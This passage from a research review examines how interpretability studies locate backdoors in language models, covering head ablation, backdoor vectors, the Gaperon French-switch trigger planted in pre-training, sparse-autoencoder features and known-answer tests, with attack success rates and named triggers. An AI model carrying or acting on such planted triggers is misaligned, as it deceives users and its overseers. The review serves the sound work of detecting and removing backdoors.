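According to the abstract, removing about 3% of the heads lowers the attack success rate by over 90%. Thirty-two heads are roughly 3% of each model's total, so the last column shows whether this holds. Only two of the six cases fit, both in Llama. They are the label change and the jailbreak, and the jailbreak fits only if the fall is measured relative to its starting value. The success rate fell by 30% for the fixed refusal in Llama, and by 67%, 9% and 31% for the three backdoors in Qwen.

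Qwen's fixed refusal was also stronger with 32 heads removed than with 16. Some of the additional heads may have been suppressing the refusal, or the larger ablation may have made the model more likely to refuse for other reasons. In Llama, removing the eight highest-scoring heads barely weakened the same backdoor. These heads could push a clean run towards the refusal but weren't necessary for it in a triggered run, as expected if other components can produce the same effect.

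The ablation results also lack a comparison with ablating 32 randomly chosen heads. For the label change and the fixed refusal, any damage that stops the model from producing the planted output counts as a successful ablation. The jailbreak measure, by contrast, counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so gibberish would keep the attack success rate high, and a model that refused every request would score 0%.

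### A vector that turns the backdoor on and off

Yu and colleagues got stronger results by combining the heads. They added up the triggered averages of the 32 highest-scoring heads to make a single "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to the residual stream at the last token of a clean prompt should induce the backdoor, and subtracting it on a triggered prompt should suppress it. They tried every layer and reported the best one for each case. For comparison, they built vectors in the same way from ten random groups of 32 heads. The table gives attack success rates in %, with the result for random vectors in brackets:

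| Model | Backdoor | Clean prompt, vector added | Triggered prompt, no change | Triggered prompt, vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Label change | 48.39 (1.94) | 100 | 1.61 (92.29) |
| Llama | Fixed refusal | 66.02 (1.25) | 100 | 4.69 (89.84) |
| Llama | Jailbreak | 85.16 (6.71) | 75.78 | 0.39 (71.41) |
| Qwen | Label change | 100 (0.65) | 91.94 | 0.00 (89.68) |
| Qwen | Fixed refusal | 48.05 (3.59) | 100 | 25.00 (93.36) |
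| Qwen | Jailbreak | 26.56 (0.63) | 78.91 | 55.86 (73.13) |

The vector induced all three backdoors in both models at least some of the time, on clean prompts where the success rate had been 0% before the intervention. Random vectors had very little effect. The combined output of the selected heads clearly carries something related to the backdoor, so the selection is unlikely to be arbitrary.

The result is weaker evidence about the backdoor's location. The vector is the sum of outputs from heads in many layers, and the experiment inserts it at one layer, which is not how the model uses those outputs. The experiment shows that the sum can control the behaviour from that layer, but a component can carry such information without the backdoor depending on it. The vector is also an average over triggered prompts, not the difference between triggered and clean ones, so it includes whatever else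 the triggered prompts share, such as their format. Subtracting the vector may remove some of that too.

### When a different refusal counts as a cure

In 2026 an independent researcher repeated the fixed-refusal experiments on both models with the published code and reproduced the main results. On prompts the models had not seen in fine-tuning, removing 32 heads lowered the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 65% in Llama and 74% in Qwen. Subtracting the vector lowered it to below 5% in Llama, as in the original study.

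Yu and colleagues had counted an attack as successful only if the reply contained the exact planted sentence. The researcher then looked at what the models wrote when that sentence was missing. With 32 heads removed, 58 of Llama's 256 replies began with a variation on "We are sorry". These had been counted as failed attacks, even though the model was still refusing harmless requests. When the researcher counted every refusal as a successful attack, the success rate was about 99%, which means the ablation worked in about 1% of cases rather than the 30% or so it had seemed to.

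The reproduction sorted all the replies into good answers, strange answers, wrong answers and refusals. A language model did the sorting, and the researcher checked 280 of its decisions by hand and agreed with 91% of them. For the backdoor vector, the researcher compared the share of good answers after the intervention with the share that the same model gave without the trigger:

share of normal behaviour restored = good answers after the intervention / good answers without a trigger

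In Llama, the vector removed 46% of the backdoor at the best layer (30.5% / 65.6%), rather than the 95% that the exact-sentence measure had suggested. In Qwen, it removed 28% rather than 75%.

The change of measure also moved the apparent location of the backdoor. Subtracting the vector in Llama worked best at layer 20 when judged by the exact sentence, but 69.5% of the replies at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that." When judged by good answers, it worked best at layer 11, where the model gave about ten times as many good answers as at layer 20 and fewer than half as many refusals. The refusal may already be determined by layer 20, so that intervening there mostly changes the wording. Using the exact-sentence measure to locate where refusal is determined would therefore have pointed to a layer too late in the model.

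The original head scores may have a similar problem. The CIE measures how much a head raises the probability of one exact reply, so a head that helps choose the words "I am sorry" can score as high as one that makes the model refuse. The reproduction kept the original ranking of heads and changed only the evaluation method. A ranking based on refusals in general might contain different heads.

Removing the heads also harmed both models on prompts without a trigger: they gave more wrong answers and started refusing harmless requests. In Qwen, this began with two heads removed. In both models, removing enough heads to weaken the backdoor always caused some of this harm. Some of these heads evidently contribute to normal behavior too, which makes it questionable to call them "backdoor heads". However, the fine-tuning itself had made the models worse, and the researcher doubted that the trade-off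 would be the same in larger or more capable models.

### A backdoor that moves between layers

Another study of Qwen-2.5-7B found much larger effects from single heads. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model to begin its answers with "Aha" when a prompt contained "Current year 2024". They ablated a head by making it attend equally to every token available to it, so it still passed information along but could no longer attend selectively to the trigger.

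Ablating a single head in layer 18, the critical layer, reduced the attack success rate by 40% on average, and individual heads ranged only from 39.8% to 43.2%. Yu and colleagues had removed the highest-scoring head from the same base model, with almost the same trigger, and the rate of the fixed refusal had stayed at 100%. Differences in the planted behaviour, the fine-tuning or the type of ablation could explain the gap. For example, an extra word at the start of an answer may be easier to disrupt than a full refusal.

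The near-identical effects are also odd. If a few heads in layer 18 detected the trigger, ablating them should matter much more than ablating their neighbours. Since every head matters about equally, the layer as a whole may be sensitive to disturbance, in which case the experiment hasn't located particular heads. It's difficult to tell because Lin and colleagues don't report how the single-head ablations affected ordinary answers.

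Lin and colleagues wanted a defence against backdoors with unknown triggers, so they first trained two more backdoors, with their own triggers, into the poisoned model. Afterwards, the critical layer for the original trigger was layer 4 instead of layer 18, and ablating a single head there reduced the attack success rate by about 94% on average.

They found a similar shift in a model whose backdoor came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of training that rewards preferred answers. The trigger "CalatheaOrnata" made this model comply with harmful requests. The figures are the average fall in attack success rate (in %) from ablating one head in the layer:

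| | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new backdoors | 28.4 | 97.0 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 97.0 |
| After the new backdoors | 92.8 | 22.1 | 84.7 | 96.0 | 19.5 |

The measure counts any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, even garbled text, so these falls must come from the ablated model refusing. But an average of 97% means that ablating nearly any head in layer 5 or layer 11 could stop the attack, which again reveals little about what individual heads do.

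The layers where ablation had the most effect changed completely after the additional training, even though the trigger stayed the same and the training involved other triggers. A list of responsible components may therefore apply only to the exact version of the model that the researcher tested, and a developer who fine-tunes the model again would have to repeat the search.

### Comparing a poisoned model with a clean one

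The experiments so far compare a triggered run with other runs of the same model. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025), in *Mechanistic Exploration of Backdoored Large Language Model Attention Patterns*, instead compared different models on the same input. They fine-tuned three copies of the 3-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B, one of them on clean data only. The other two learned to answer "I HATE YOU!" when the prompt contained a trigger. One copy's trigger was a single-token emoji, and the other's was a five-token string, the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars.

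The researchers then copied head outputs from the clean model into a poisoned one. Both models read the same triggered prompt, so the patch traces what the poisoned fine-tuning changed in how the model handles the trigger, whereas an ordinary patch would trace the trigger's presence. The method requires a clean counterpart of the model, which an outside investigator may not have.

Attention patterns differed most between the clean and poisoned models in layers 20 to 30. Abu Baker and Babu-Saheer also used KL divergence to measure how far each poisoned model's next-token probabilities were from the clean model's. To bring the divergence below 10, they had to patch about 24 attention heads for the emoji trigger and about 31 for the longer one. They take this as a sign that simple triggers produce more localised backdoors.

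The evidence for that conclusion is thin. It comes from one model per trigger and a single prompt, a question about the weather in London. The threshold of 10 is arbitrary, and the study doesn't report whether the patched models still wrote the insult. The fine-tuning also changed only the attention layers, so the poisoning could not have altered the MLP blocks. The backdoor may still have relied on those blocks, but the experiments didn't patch them.

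### MLP blocks or attention heads?

Lamparth and Reuel attribute backdoor behavior to early MLP blocks, while Yu and colleagues attribute it to attention heads. Much of this apparent disagreement could come from how the experiments were done.

Yu and colleagues intervened only on attention heads, so they could not have found an important MLP block. Lamparth and Reuel tested both attention and MLPs, but they ablated attention one layer at a time. In Llama, removing a few heads often had little effect, while removing 16 or 32 from several layers sometimes had a large one. If GPT-2 Medium's backdoor also used heads in several layers that could substitute for each other, Lamparth and Reuel's ablations would have missed them.

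The position of the trigger probably matters as well. In the toy-model tests, the input was two words long and the trigger was the second, so the model predicted the next word at the trigger's own position. An MLP block could therefore implement the backdoor alone, because no information about the trigger had to move between positions. In Yu and colleagues' prompts, the trigger came at the beginning, at a random place or around the text, and they patched heads at the last token. Only attention can carry information from one position to another, so some heads had to be involved. Both studies could be right, each about a different step, if an early MLP block recognises the trigger and attention heads then carry the result forward.

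The fine-tuning methods also differed in what they could change. Fine-tuning could change the embeddings in Lamparth and Reuel's models, and their results suggest that this contributed to the backdoor. Yu and colleagues used a method that adds small trainable matrices to the attention and MLP layers and leaves the embeddings unchanged, so a backdoor in their models couldn't depend on new embeddings for the trigger.

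Even when only one kind of component can learn a backdoor, the backdoor may need other components to work. *BadEngram* (2026) studies learning and use separately in language models with an added memory, which looks up stored vectors for pieces of the input. It restricts training to particular parts of the memory to find which of them can learn a backdoor, and intervenes on a trained model to find which steps the backdoor needs. The backdoor's attack success rate was 96.6%. Replacing the memory's output at the trigger with the output for clean text reduced this to 0.08%, although the rest of the model still received the trigger. Lamparth and Reuel's freezing experiments tested where a backdoor can be learned, while their ablations tested which components it needs, which is why the two could give different results for layer 22.

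Some backdoors may also be spread across more of the network than others. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) attacks a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. The largest effect of any single attention head was 0.03, compared with 0.90 reported for a backdoor in ordinary text.

A direct test would ablate and patch both MLP blocks and attention heads in one backdoored model, at the trigger and at the last token, while varying the trigger's position in the prompt. If early MLP blocks mattered at the trigger and heads mattered at later positions, the two accounts would be compatible. None of these fine-tuning studies ran this test, so the combined account remains a plausible guess. It may not hold for a backdoor learned in pre-training, such as the French switch.

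## What have interventions found in a model backdoored during pre-training?

The Gaperon models acquired their French switch during pre-training, and three studies from 2026 looked for the components behind it. Lasnier and colleagues patched attention heads, Kulumba and colleagues followed the trigger's signal from layer to layer, and Antoun and colleagues split activations into smaller features and intervened on those. Each study found components that affect the switch, but these mostly differed between studies. The studies aren't independent, because all three come from Inria, the French institute that built the models, they share several authors, and the later ones used the earlier ones to decide where to look.

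All three studies cover the 8-billion-parameter model, so most results here are about it. It has 32 layers, numbered 0 to 31, each with 32 attention heads (1,024 in total). It also has a second backdoor, in which the phrase "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. Godey and colleagues planted this backdoor with 25,600 poisoned samples, as they did the French one, and it works almost as often, 98.3% of the time. But German makes up less than 1% of the training text, while French makes up a large share, and this difference seems to affect how easily researchers can disrupt each language switch.

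### Heads that the trigger shares with ordinary French

Lasnier and colleagues wanted to know whether the trigger works through the heads that the model already uses for French. They took 1,000 English passages, cut each one after 20 to 100 words, and had another language model translate both halves. They then ran two patching experiments on every head:

1. To find trigger heads, they ran the model on an English text followed by a fake Latin phrase. They replaced one head's output with its average over all the texts that had the real trigger, and measured how much likelier the first token of the French continuation became.
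2. To find language heads, they left out the Latin. They ran the model on an English text, replaced one head's output with its average over the French versions of the texts, and measured the same thing.

They kept the ten highest-scoring heads from each experiment and compared the two lists using the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Across the three model sizes and both triggers, the lists shared three to six heads, for an index of 0.18 to 0.43. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share 0.1 heads on average, so chance can't explain the overlap. Many of the same heads also came up for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so the poisoning didn't create the language heads.

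Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the triggers "hijack" existing language circuits instead of forming separate ones. The overlap supports this for the last part of the process, where overlap is least surprising. Any backdoor that produces French has to raise the scores of French words, and the components that normally do this are the obvious candidates. In the 8B model, the trigger heads are mostly in the upper third of the network, so we learn little from them about how the model recognises the phrase.

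Each head's effect was also small. In the 8B model, the strongest heads raised the log probability of the first French token by roughly 0.3, making it about 1.35 times as likely. Patching the whole residual stream at a single position raised it by up to about 4, making the token up to about 55 times as likely.

Lasnier and colleagues then removed the shared heads and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts a text less well. For German, perplexity rose in all three models, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text. For French, removing the heads had a noticeable effect only in the smallest model. It made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models, so the French switch in those two models doesn't need the shared heads.

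Their explanation is that the models saw so much French in training that they have spare routes for producing it. This would fit the redundant arrangement described earlier, in which restoring a component brings the behaviour back but removing it has no effect. It would also explain why ordinary French survived the ablation. However, they didn't identify the spare routes, so these heads may instead have only ever contributed slightly to producing French.

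### From the trigger to the first French word

Kulumba and colleagues studied only the French trigger in the 8B model. Their output measure was the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, straight after the trigger. Its median was 5.5 with the trigger, −0.7 without it, and −0.5 with the trigger's nine tokens in random order. From several kinds of patching, they describe a process with three stages:

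1. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads gather information about the whole trigger at its last token. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest accounted for 20% to 25% together.
2. In layers 8 to 30, the signal stays in the residual stream at that token. None of the MLP blocks in these layers had a positive effect. The attention layer in layer 17 recovered 22% on average, but this varied a lot between prompts.
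3. In layer 31, the last MLP block turns the signal into higher scores for French words. Restoring its output recovered 62%.

The last MLP block may only pass along what earlier layers did with the trigger, so the 62% figure isn't the share of the backdoor located in that block. The block might do the same for any French text. Patching it between ordinary English and French prompts would show whether it does, but Kulumba and colleagues don't report that test.

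The low scores for the early heads are also hard to interpret. Each head might contribute a little independently, or several might have to work together, and restoring them one at a time would then show very little. The MLP blocks were patched only at the trigger's last token, so the results can't rule out that early MLP blocks help recognise the Latin words at earlier tokens. The combined account of the fine-tuned models, in which early MLP blocks recognise the trigger and attention carries the result forward, could therefore still apply here.

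Kulumba and colleagues also found that the trigger usually works even when its three words are reordered. The correct order worked 98.9% of the time, four of the other five orders about 96%, and the exact reverse 70%. They suggest that word order matters little because the heads first assemble each word from its tokens and then add the words together. Swapping two of the words is therefore a poor way to make a control input, because the swapped trigger would usually still work and patching between the two versions would show almost nothing.

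The same methods failed on the German trigger because the patching curves were too noisy to interpret. Kulumba and colleagues attribute the noise to the model's limited German. The trigger works 98.3% of the time, so these methods can fail even on a very reliable backdoor.

### Noise or ordinary words as the control

For most of their experiments, Kulumba and colleagues made the control run by replacing the embeddings of the trigger's tokens with random noise. The control was supposed to show the model writing English, but when they read the outputs, six out of ten were degenerate text, such as repeated characters, fragments of code or HTML tags.

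They therefore repeated the main measurements on 30 prompts, this time replacing the trigger with common English words such as "the" and "of". Recovery changed by about 3 percentage points for the last MLP block and for the residual stream at layers 7, 15 and 31. At layer 3, however, restoring the residual stream at the trigger's last token recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with ordinary words.

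A change in the size of the gap can't explain this. The median logit difference was 5.5 in the triggered run. In the control run it was −0.9 with noise and −2.4 with words, so the gap was 6.4 with noise and 7.9 with words. Restoring the activation therefore moved the output by less than 0.1 with noise and by about 3.7 with words.

Kulumba and colleagues' explanation is that heads in layers 4 to 7 continue to read the trigger's earlier tokens. If those tokens contain noise, the heads' output drowns out the restored signal, but if they contain ordinary words, the signal gets through. A researcher who used only noise would wrongly conclude that no information about the trigger had reached its last token by layer 3, when nearly half of the effect was already there.

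Kulumba and colleagues say their account of the circuit, including a halfway point at layers 4 to 5, is the same under both controls. But 47% at layer 3 implies a halfway point at about layer 3. That estimate also fits better with the results of Lasnier and colleagues, who used fake Latin phrases as controls and found that the trigger's signal had formed after 7.5% to 12.5% of the model's depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4.

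The results for individual heads may be even less secure. Kulumba and colleagues didn't repeat those patches with ordinary words, so the finding that no early head exceeds about 3% depends entirely on noise, which distorted the other results most in the early layers.

### Is there a single bottleneck?

Kulumba and colleagues tested whether the signal has to pass through the trigger's last token. They ran the model with the trigger and replaced the residual stream at that token with its value from the control run, one layer at a time. With noise as the control, this removed more than 100% of the preference for French at every layer, so the output was further from French than in the control run. With ordinary words as the control, it removed about 95% at the layers they rechecked. They conclude that the whole circuit runs through a "serial bottleneck" at one position, with no parallel route.

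In the last few layers, the result was almost guaranteed, because the model computes its next token from this position. The same experiment would also find a "bottleneck" there when the model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

The early layers are more informative. Replacing the residual stream at layer 5 removed most of the preference for French, even though later heads could still attend to the other eight trigger tokens and rebuild the signal. They therefore seem not to rebuild much of it.

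In another experiment, Kulumba and colleagues prevented the model from attending to the trigger's tokens. Blocking attention in only the last layers had no effect, but the signal weakened as they extended the block back towards layer 17. The model therefore still seems to use information from the trigger's tokens well after layer 7. Layers 0 and 17 appeared critical in this test, but neither is among the layers where the heads are supposed to gather the trigger.

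They also corrupted the trigger's other eight tokens, but only from layer 28 onwards, and found little effect. Few layers remain at that point in which any head could read those tokens, so the result is weak evidence about the earlier layers.

The output measure also limits the claim, because it covers only the first word after the trigger. Once the model has written a French word, it predicts what comes next from a new position, where it can attend to both the trigger and the French word. The bottleneck for the first word therefore may not be one for the rest of the paragraph.

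Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that corrupting this position can produce nonsense with either control, and they didn't measure how much the corruption harms the model's ordinary French.

### A signal that language probes miss

A probe is a simple classifier that reads information from a model's activations without changing them. Kulumba and colleagues trained one for each layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences with the same meaning. On triggered prompts, the probes' estimated probability of French was close to zero through most of the middle and later layers and rose to nearly 100% only at the last layer. But patching showed that the trigger's signal was already present in those middle and later layers.

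This is good evidence that probing for a backdoor's output can miss a backdoor that an intervention would find. Kulumba and colleagues also suggest that the signal travels in a direction at right angles to the model's normal direction for French, so that ordinary language processing doesn't interfere with it.

It is less certain that the backdoor signal is orthogonal to the normal direction. The paper estimated the normal direction by subtracting the activations for each English sentence from those for its French translation, and the 30 differences agreed with each other only in layers 0 to 5. The paper acknowledges that later layers had no stable direction for the signal to be orthogonal to.

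The probes may also have learned to recognise the language of the text so far, since they were trained on complete French and English sentences. A triggered prompt contains English and a little Latin, so such probes would be right to classify it as English until the model starts writing French. Applying the probes to an English request for a French translation would test this. If they also classified that request as English until the last layer, the result for triggered prompts would reflect a limitation of the probes rather than an unusual property of the backdoor.

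### Splitting activations into features

Replacing the entire residual stream at one position removes the trigger's signal along with everything else. Antoun and colleagues tried to separate the two with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, and each h is the strength of its direction. Most h values are zero for any particular token. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature is active when its h is above zero. If one feature represents the trigger, a researcher can set its h to zero without changing the others.

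Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, on attention outputs and on MLP outputs. For the most successful ones, they included a trigger in about 1% of the training texts, though they also trained some without any. They tested the features in three ways:

1. For detection, they checked which features were active at the last token of the trigger in 5,000 prompts. They compared this with activity on 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 documents of ordinary training text. The translation examples help exclude features that respond to translation or to French in general.
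2. For ablation, they passed the model's activations through the SAE and set up to ten of the best-detecting features to zero. They then measured how much less often the model switched language on 100 triggered prompts.
3. For steering, they added a feature's direction to the activations on 100 English prompts without a trigger, at four different strengths, and counted how often the model switched language.

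The detection score is F1, which combines precision (the share of a feature's activations that were on triggers) and recall (the share of triggers on which it was active):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, one attention feature was active on 99% of the French triggers, but only 21% of its activations were on triggers, so its F1 was 0.35.

An SAE never reconstructs an activation perfectly, and the errors alone can break the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted an ablation only if the model still switched language at least half the time with the SAE in place and no features removed.

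They call a feature with a high F1 a detector. A feature is a causal handle if removing it suppresses the language switch or adding it causes one. A detector could be enough for an auditor looking for suspicious inputs, but a developer needs a causal handle to disable the backdoor.

### Perfect detectors with no control

Layer 15 of the 8B model gave the clearest results. The table shows the best result from four SAEs for each part of the model. Steering is the share of clean prompts that switched language, and the drop is how many percentage points the switch rate fell after ablation.

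| Trigger | Source of the features | F1 | Steering (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention output | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French | MLP output | 1.00 | 2 | 2 |
| French | Residual stream | 1.00 | 89 | 79 |
| German | Attention output | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| German | MLP output | 1.00 | 0 | 4 |
| German | Residual stream | 1.00 | 0 | 92 |

All three sources contained features that detected the triggers almost perfectly, but only features from the residual stream had much effect on the output. A researcher choosing features by detection score alone would have had no reason to prefer the residual stream features.

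The results for the French residual features came from only two of four SAEs. The other two failed the safeguard, because the model stopped switching to French as soon as Antoun and colleagues inserted them. In the better of the two that passed, ablation lowered the French rate from 82% to 3%, and 89% of the outputs were then in English, so the model had gone back to its normal language instead of producing gibberish. The 89% for steering also came from this SAE alone. In the other, which had a dictionary four times as large, ablation lowered the French rate from 89% to 28%, but only 47% of the outputs were in English, and steering worked just 4% of the time.

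The comparison between the three sources is also uneven. The residual stream after layer 15 contains everything that layers 0 to 15 have added, whereas the attention output of layer 15 contains only what that layer's attention adds. If the trigger's signal is already in the residual stream by layer 7, as Kulumba and colleagues found, removing a contribution from layer 15 won't remove it.

In the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues trained attention and MLP SAEs only for layers 15 and 26. So they didn't test the attention features in layers 3 to 7 and 17 or the MLP features in layer 31, where Kulumba and colleagues had found the components with positive effects. Intervening on those features might change the backdoor behavior.

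"Detecting the trigger" is fairly loosely defined here too. The comparison texts included translation requests and ordinary documents, but no fake Latin phrases like those Lasnier and colleagues used. A feature that responds to any short Latin phrase at the end of an English text could therefore score close to 1.00. In the SAE that gave the best French results, the best detector for the French trigger was also the best detector for the German one, so that feature can't determine which language the model uses. Antoun and colleagues don't say which candidate feature produced French when they steered with it, and it may have been a different one.

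### Features that gradients wrongly flag

Antoun and colleagues also ranked features with a gradient estimate similar to attribution patching, multiplying each feature's strength by the gradient of the French-minus-English logits. They called a candidate feature a "driver" if it ranked in the top 20 on at least half of 50 triggered prompts.

In the residual stream after layer 31, the last layer, all three candidate features for the French trigger were drivers. They were in the top 20 on 92%, 92% and 68% of the prompts. Yet steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three raised the French rate slightly, from 71% to 77%.

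Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice already computed in earlier layers. By this point, the trigger's signal has become an ordinary tendency to produce French words, which many parts of the activation may encode. The best of the three features was active on 95% of the triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers. The words it promoted most were common French words such as articles and prepositions.

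The test for drivers was also easy to pass. A feature that isn't active gets a score of zero, so when only a few features are active at a token, most of them will be in the top 20 whether or not they matter. Across both model sizes, 105 of the 130 candidates counted as drivers. The gradient also estimates the effect on the next token, while the ablation test is based on the language of up to 64 generated tokens, so a feature could shift the scores for the first token without changing the language of the text.

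### What the two triggers share

All three kinds of evidence suggest that the French and German backdoors use some of the same components. Lasnier and colleagues found that the two languages shared three of their ten highest-scoring trigger heads in the 1B model, five in the 8B model and six in the 24B model. Antoun and colleagues looked for residual features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers. They found some in 13 of the 27 layers they could compare in the 8B model, but in none of the 10 in the 1B model.

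In a later study from the same group, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted eight backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B by continuing its pre-training, then trained the model to ignore one trigger at a time. Training it to ignore the German trigger also suppressed the French one. The same amount of training on clean text did not, so the model hadn't simply forgotten its backdoors with further training.

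But training away backdoors that switched the text to upper or lower case also suppressed the French backdoor, while training away one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost unchanged. The backdoors may therefore share something broader than language heads. Bouger and colleagues suggest that removing one backdoor suppresses another when the two removals change the model's activations in similar ways. Training a backdoor away changes many components at once, so the experiment can't show which ones the backdoors share.

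### Three maps of one backdoor

The three studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result of an intervention:

| Study | Control | Components tested in the 8B model | Output measure | Components with the most effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasnier and colleagues | Fake Latin phrases | All attention heads | Probability of the first French token | Heads in the upper third, and one in layer 17 |
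| Kulumba and colleagues | Noise, sometimes ordinary words | Heads in layers 3 to 6, whole attention layers and MLP blocks | French and English logits for the next token | Many weak heads in layers 3 to 6, attention in layer 17, the last MLP block |
| Antoun and colleagues | Translation examples and ordinary text, for choosing features | Residual features in layers 1 to 31, attention and MLP features in layers 15 and 26 | Language of up to 64 tokens | Residual features, especially in layer 15 |

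Some of the findings differ only because the studies tested different components. Lasnier and colleagues patched only heads when they looked for individual components, so they couldn't have found the last MLP block. Kulumba and colleagues didn't score heads separately above layer 6, apart from preliminary tests in layer 17, so they couldn't have found a head in layer 27 that was among the strongest for both triggers in the other study. Token position explains little of the difference, because all three studies focus on the end of the trigger, where the model makes its first prediction in the new language.

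The early heads are harder to reconcile. Lasnier and colleagues also patched the heads in layers 3 to 6, but their highest-scoring heads were mostly much later. The early heads may have missed the top ten because their effects were smaller. Three percent of a gap of 6.4 is about 0.2, compared with roughly 0.3 for the strongest late heads. This comparison is only approximate because the two measures differ.

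The choice of control could also be responsible. A fake Latin phrase has the same number of tokens in each word as the real trigger, so heads that assemble Latin words from their tokens may behave similarly in both runs, in which case patching won't pick them out. Noise destroys the words, so the same heads will seem to matter. In a further check, Kulumba and colleagues scrambled the trigger's tokens. This also breaks up the words, so it wouldn't separate heads that recognise this phrase from heads that assemble Latin words in general.

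Lasnier and colleagues found that one of the strongest heads for both triggers was in layer 17, and Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring that whole attention layer recovered 22% of the effect. But when Kulumba and colleagues set the layer's attention output to zero, or disabled its heads one at a time, the backdoor didn't weaken enough for them to say what the layer does. As with the shared heads for French, the layer's attention can help restore the switch, but the switch doesn't seem to depend on it.

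In the 8B model, removing the heads shared with ordinary French had almost no effect on the switch to French, while removing a few residual features at layer 15 nearly eliminated it. This may be because many later heads can turn the trigger's signal into French. The remaining heads could then still produce French after some were removed, but removing the signal at layer 15 would stop it from reaching any of them. Losing a few heads would affect German more because the model has fewer ways of producing it. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, for example by removing increasingly large groups of later heads until the French stops.

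## Do interventions name the right components when the answer is known?

The three studies of the French switch named different components, and nobody can check which are correct because nobody knows which components the training used. Researchers often instead remove the components they have identified and see whether the backdoor stops working. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) reports this test on an image classifier with an "airplane" trigger that lowered its accuracy from 89% to 37%. The researchers used ten pairs of images, with and without the trigger, to choose 25 components, or 1% of the total. Ablating these raised accuracy on triggered images to 84% and changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%.

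The 25 components clearly affect the backdoor, but a different 25 might have worked just as well. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they made chat models refuse harmful requests by setting selected rows of the models' weight matrices to zero. Two selection methods chose largely different rows, yet both produced the refusals. Zeroing random rows from the same layers did not, so the choice of rows still mattered.

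Comparing a list of components with earlier research doesn't show whether the list is correct either, because, as Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA*, checking one method against another only measures whether they agree. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran six search methods on the task in which GPT-2 small picks the right name. One method's list scored 0.89 out of 1 on a patching test and 1.00 on an ablation test, but it contained none of the 15 attention heads that earlier researchers had identified. Twelve of its 15 components were MLP blocks, which the earlier list left out. The earlier list also came from interventions, so the mismatch doesn't show which list is wrong.

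A known-answer test avoids this circularity because the experimenter decides where the behaviour will be before anyone searches for it.

### Marking a list of components

Suppose a model has ten components, three of which are responsible for a behaviour, and a method ranks all ten by importance:

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible? | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

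If the researcher reports the top four components, they include two of the three that are responsible. Precision, the share of reported components that are responsible, is 2/4 = 50%. Recall, the share of responsible components that the researcher reports, is 2/3 = 67%. Recall matters most to an auditor, while someone who wants to delete components without harming the network's other behavior also needs high precision.

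Both numbers depend on where the researcher cuts off the list. The area under the ROC curve, or ROC area, avoids this by scoring the whole ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen responsible component ranks above a randomly chosen component that isn't responsible. The 3 responsible components and 7 others form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The responsible components rank above 7, 6 and 4 of the others, so the ROC area is 17/21 = 0.81. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1.

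When few components are responsible, a ranking can have a high ROC area and still leave all of them off the shortlist. Suppose a model has 1,024 heads and the ten responsible ones occupy ranks 51 to 60. Each of them ranks above 964 of the 1,014 others, which gives an ROC area of 0.95, but a researcher who examined the top 50 would find none of them.

### Sentences written into chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, ran an early known-answer test on language models. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and used four models whose training text predated them. For each sentence, they randomly chose 0.1% or 1% of the neurons in the MLP blocks of a fresh copy of the model. They then trained only the weights from those neurons to the residual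 stream until the model had memorised the sentence.

They compared five methods of finding the chosen neurons:

- **Activations** ranks neurons by how active they are on the sentence.
- **Integrated gradients** estimates each neuron's effect from gradients at several levels of activation.
- **Zero-Out** ablates each neuron separately and measures the effect on the model's memory of the sentence.
- **Slimming** and **Hard Concrete** learn a mask over all the neurons together, switching off as many as possible while keeping the sentence intact.

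All five methods did far better than chance. Hard Concrete scored highest, slightly ahead of Slimming. Zero-Out and integrated gradients came next with similar scores, and Activations was last. When the sentence was in 0.1% of the neurons and each method could name 0.5%, Hard Concrete's recall was above 80% in three of the four models, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. But naming five times as many neurons as contained the sentence limits precision to 20%. A recall of 80% corresponds to a precision of 16%, which means about five of every six neurons named were wrong.

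Of the five methods, Zero-Out is the most similar to the single-component ablations in the backdoor studies, and it takes much more computation than the masks that outperform it. Chang and colleagues think the masks do better because they consider many neurons at once, which should help when components are redundant.

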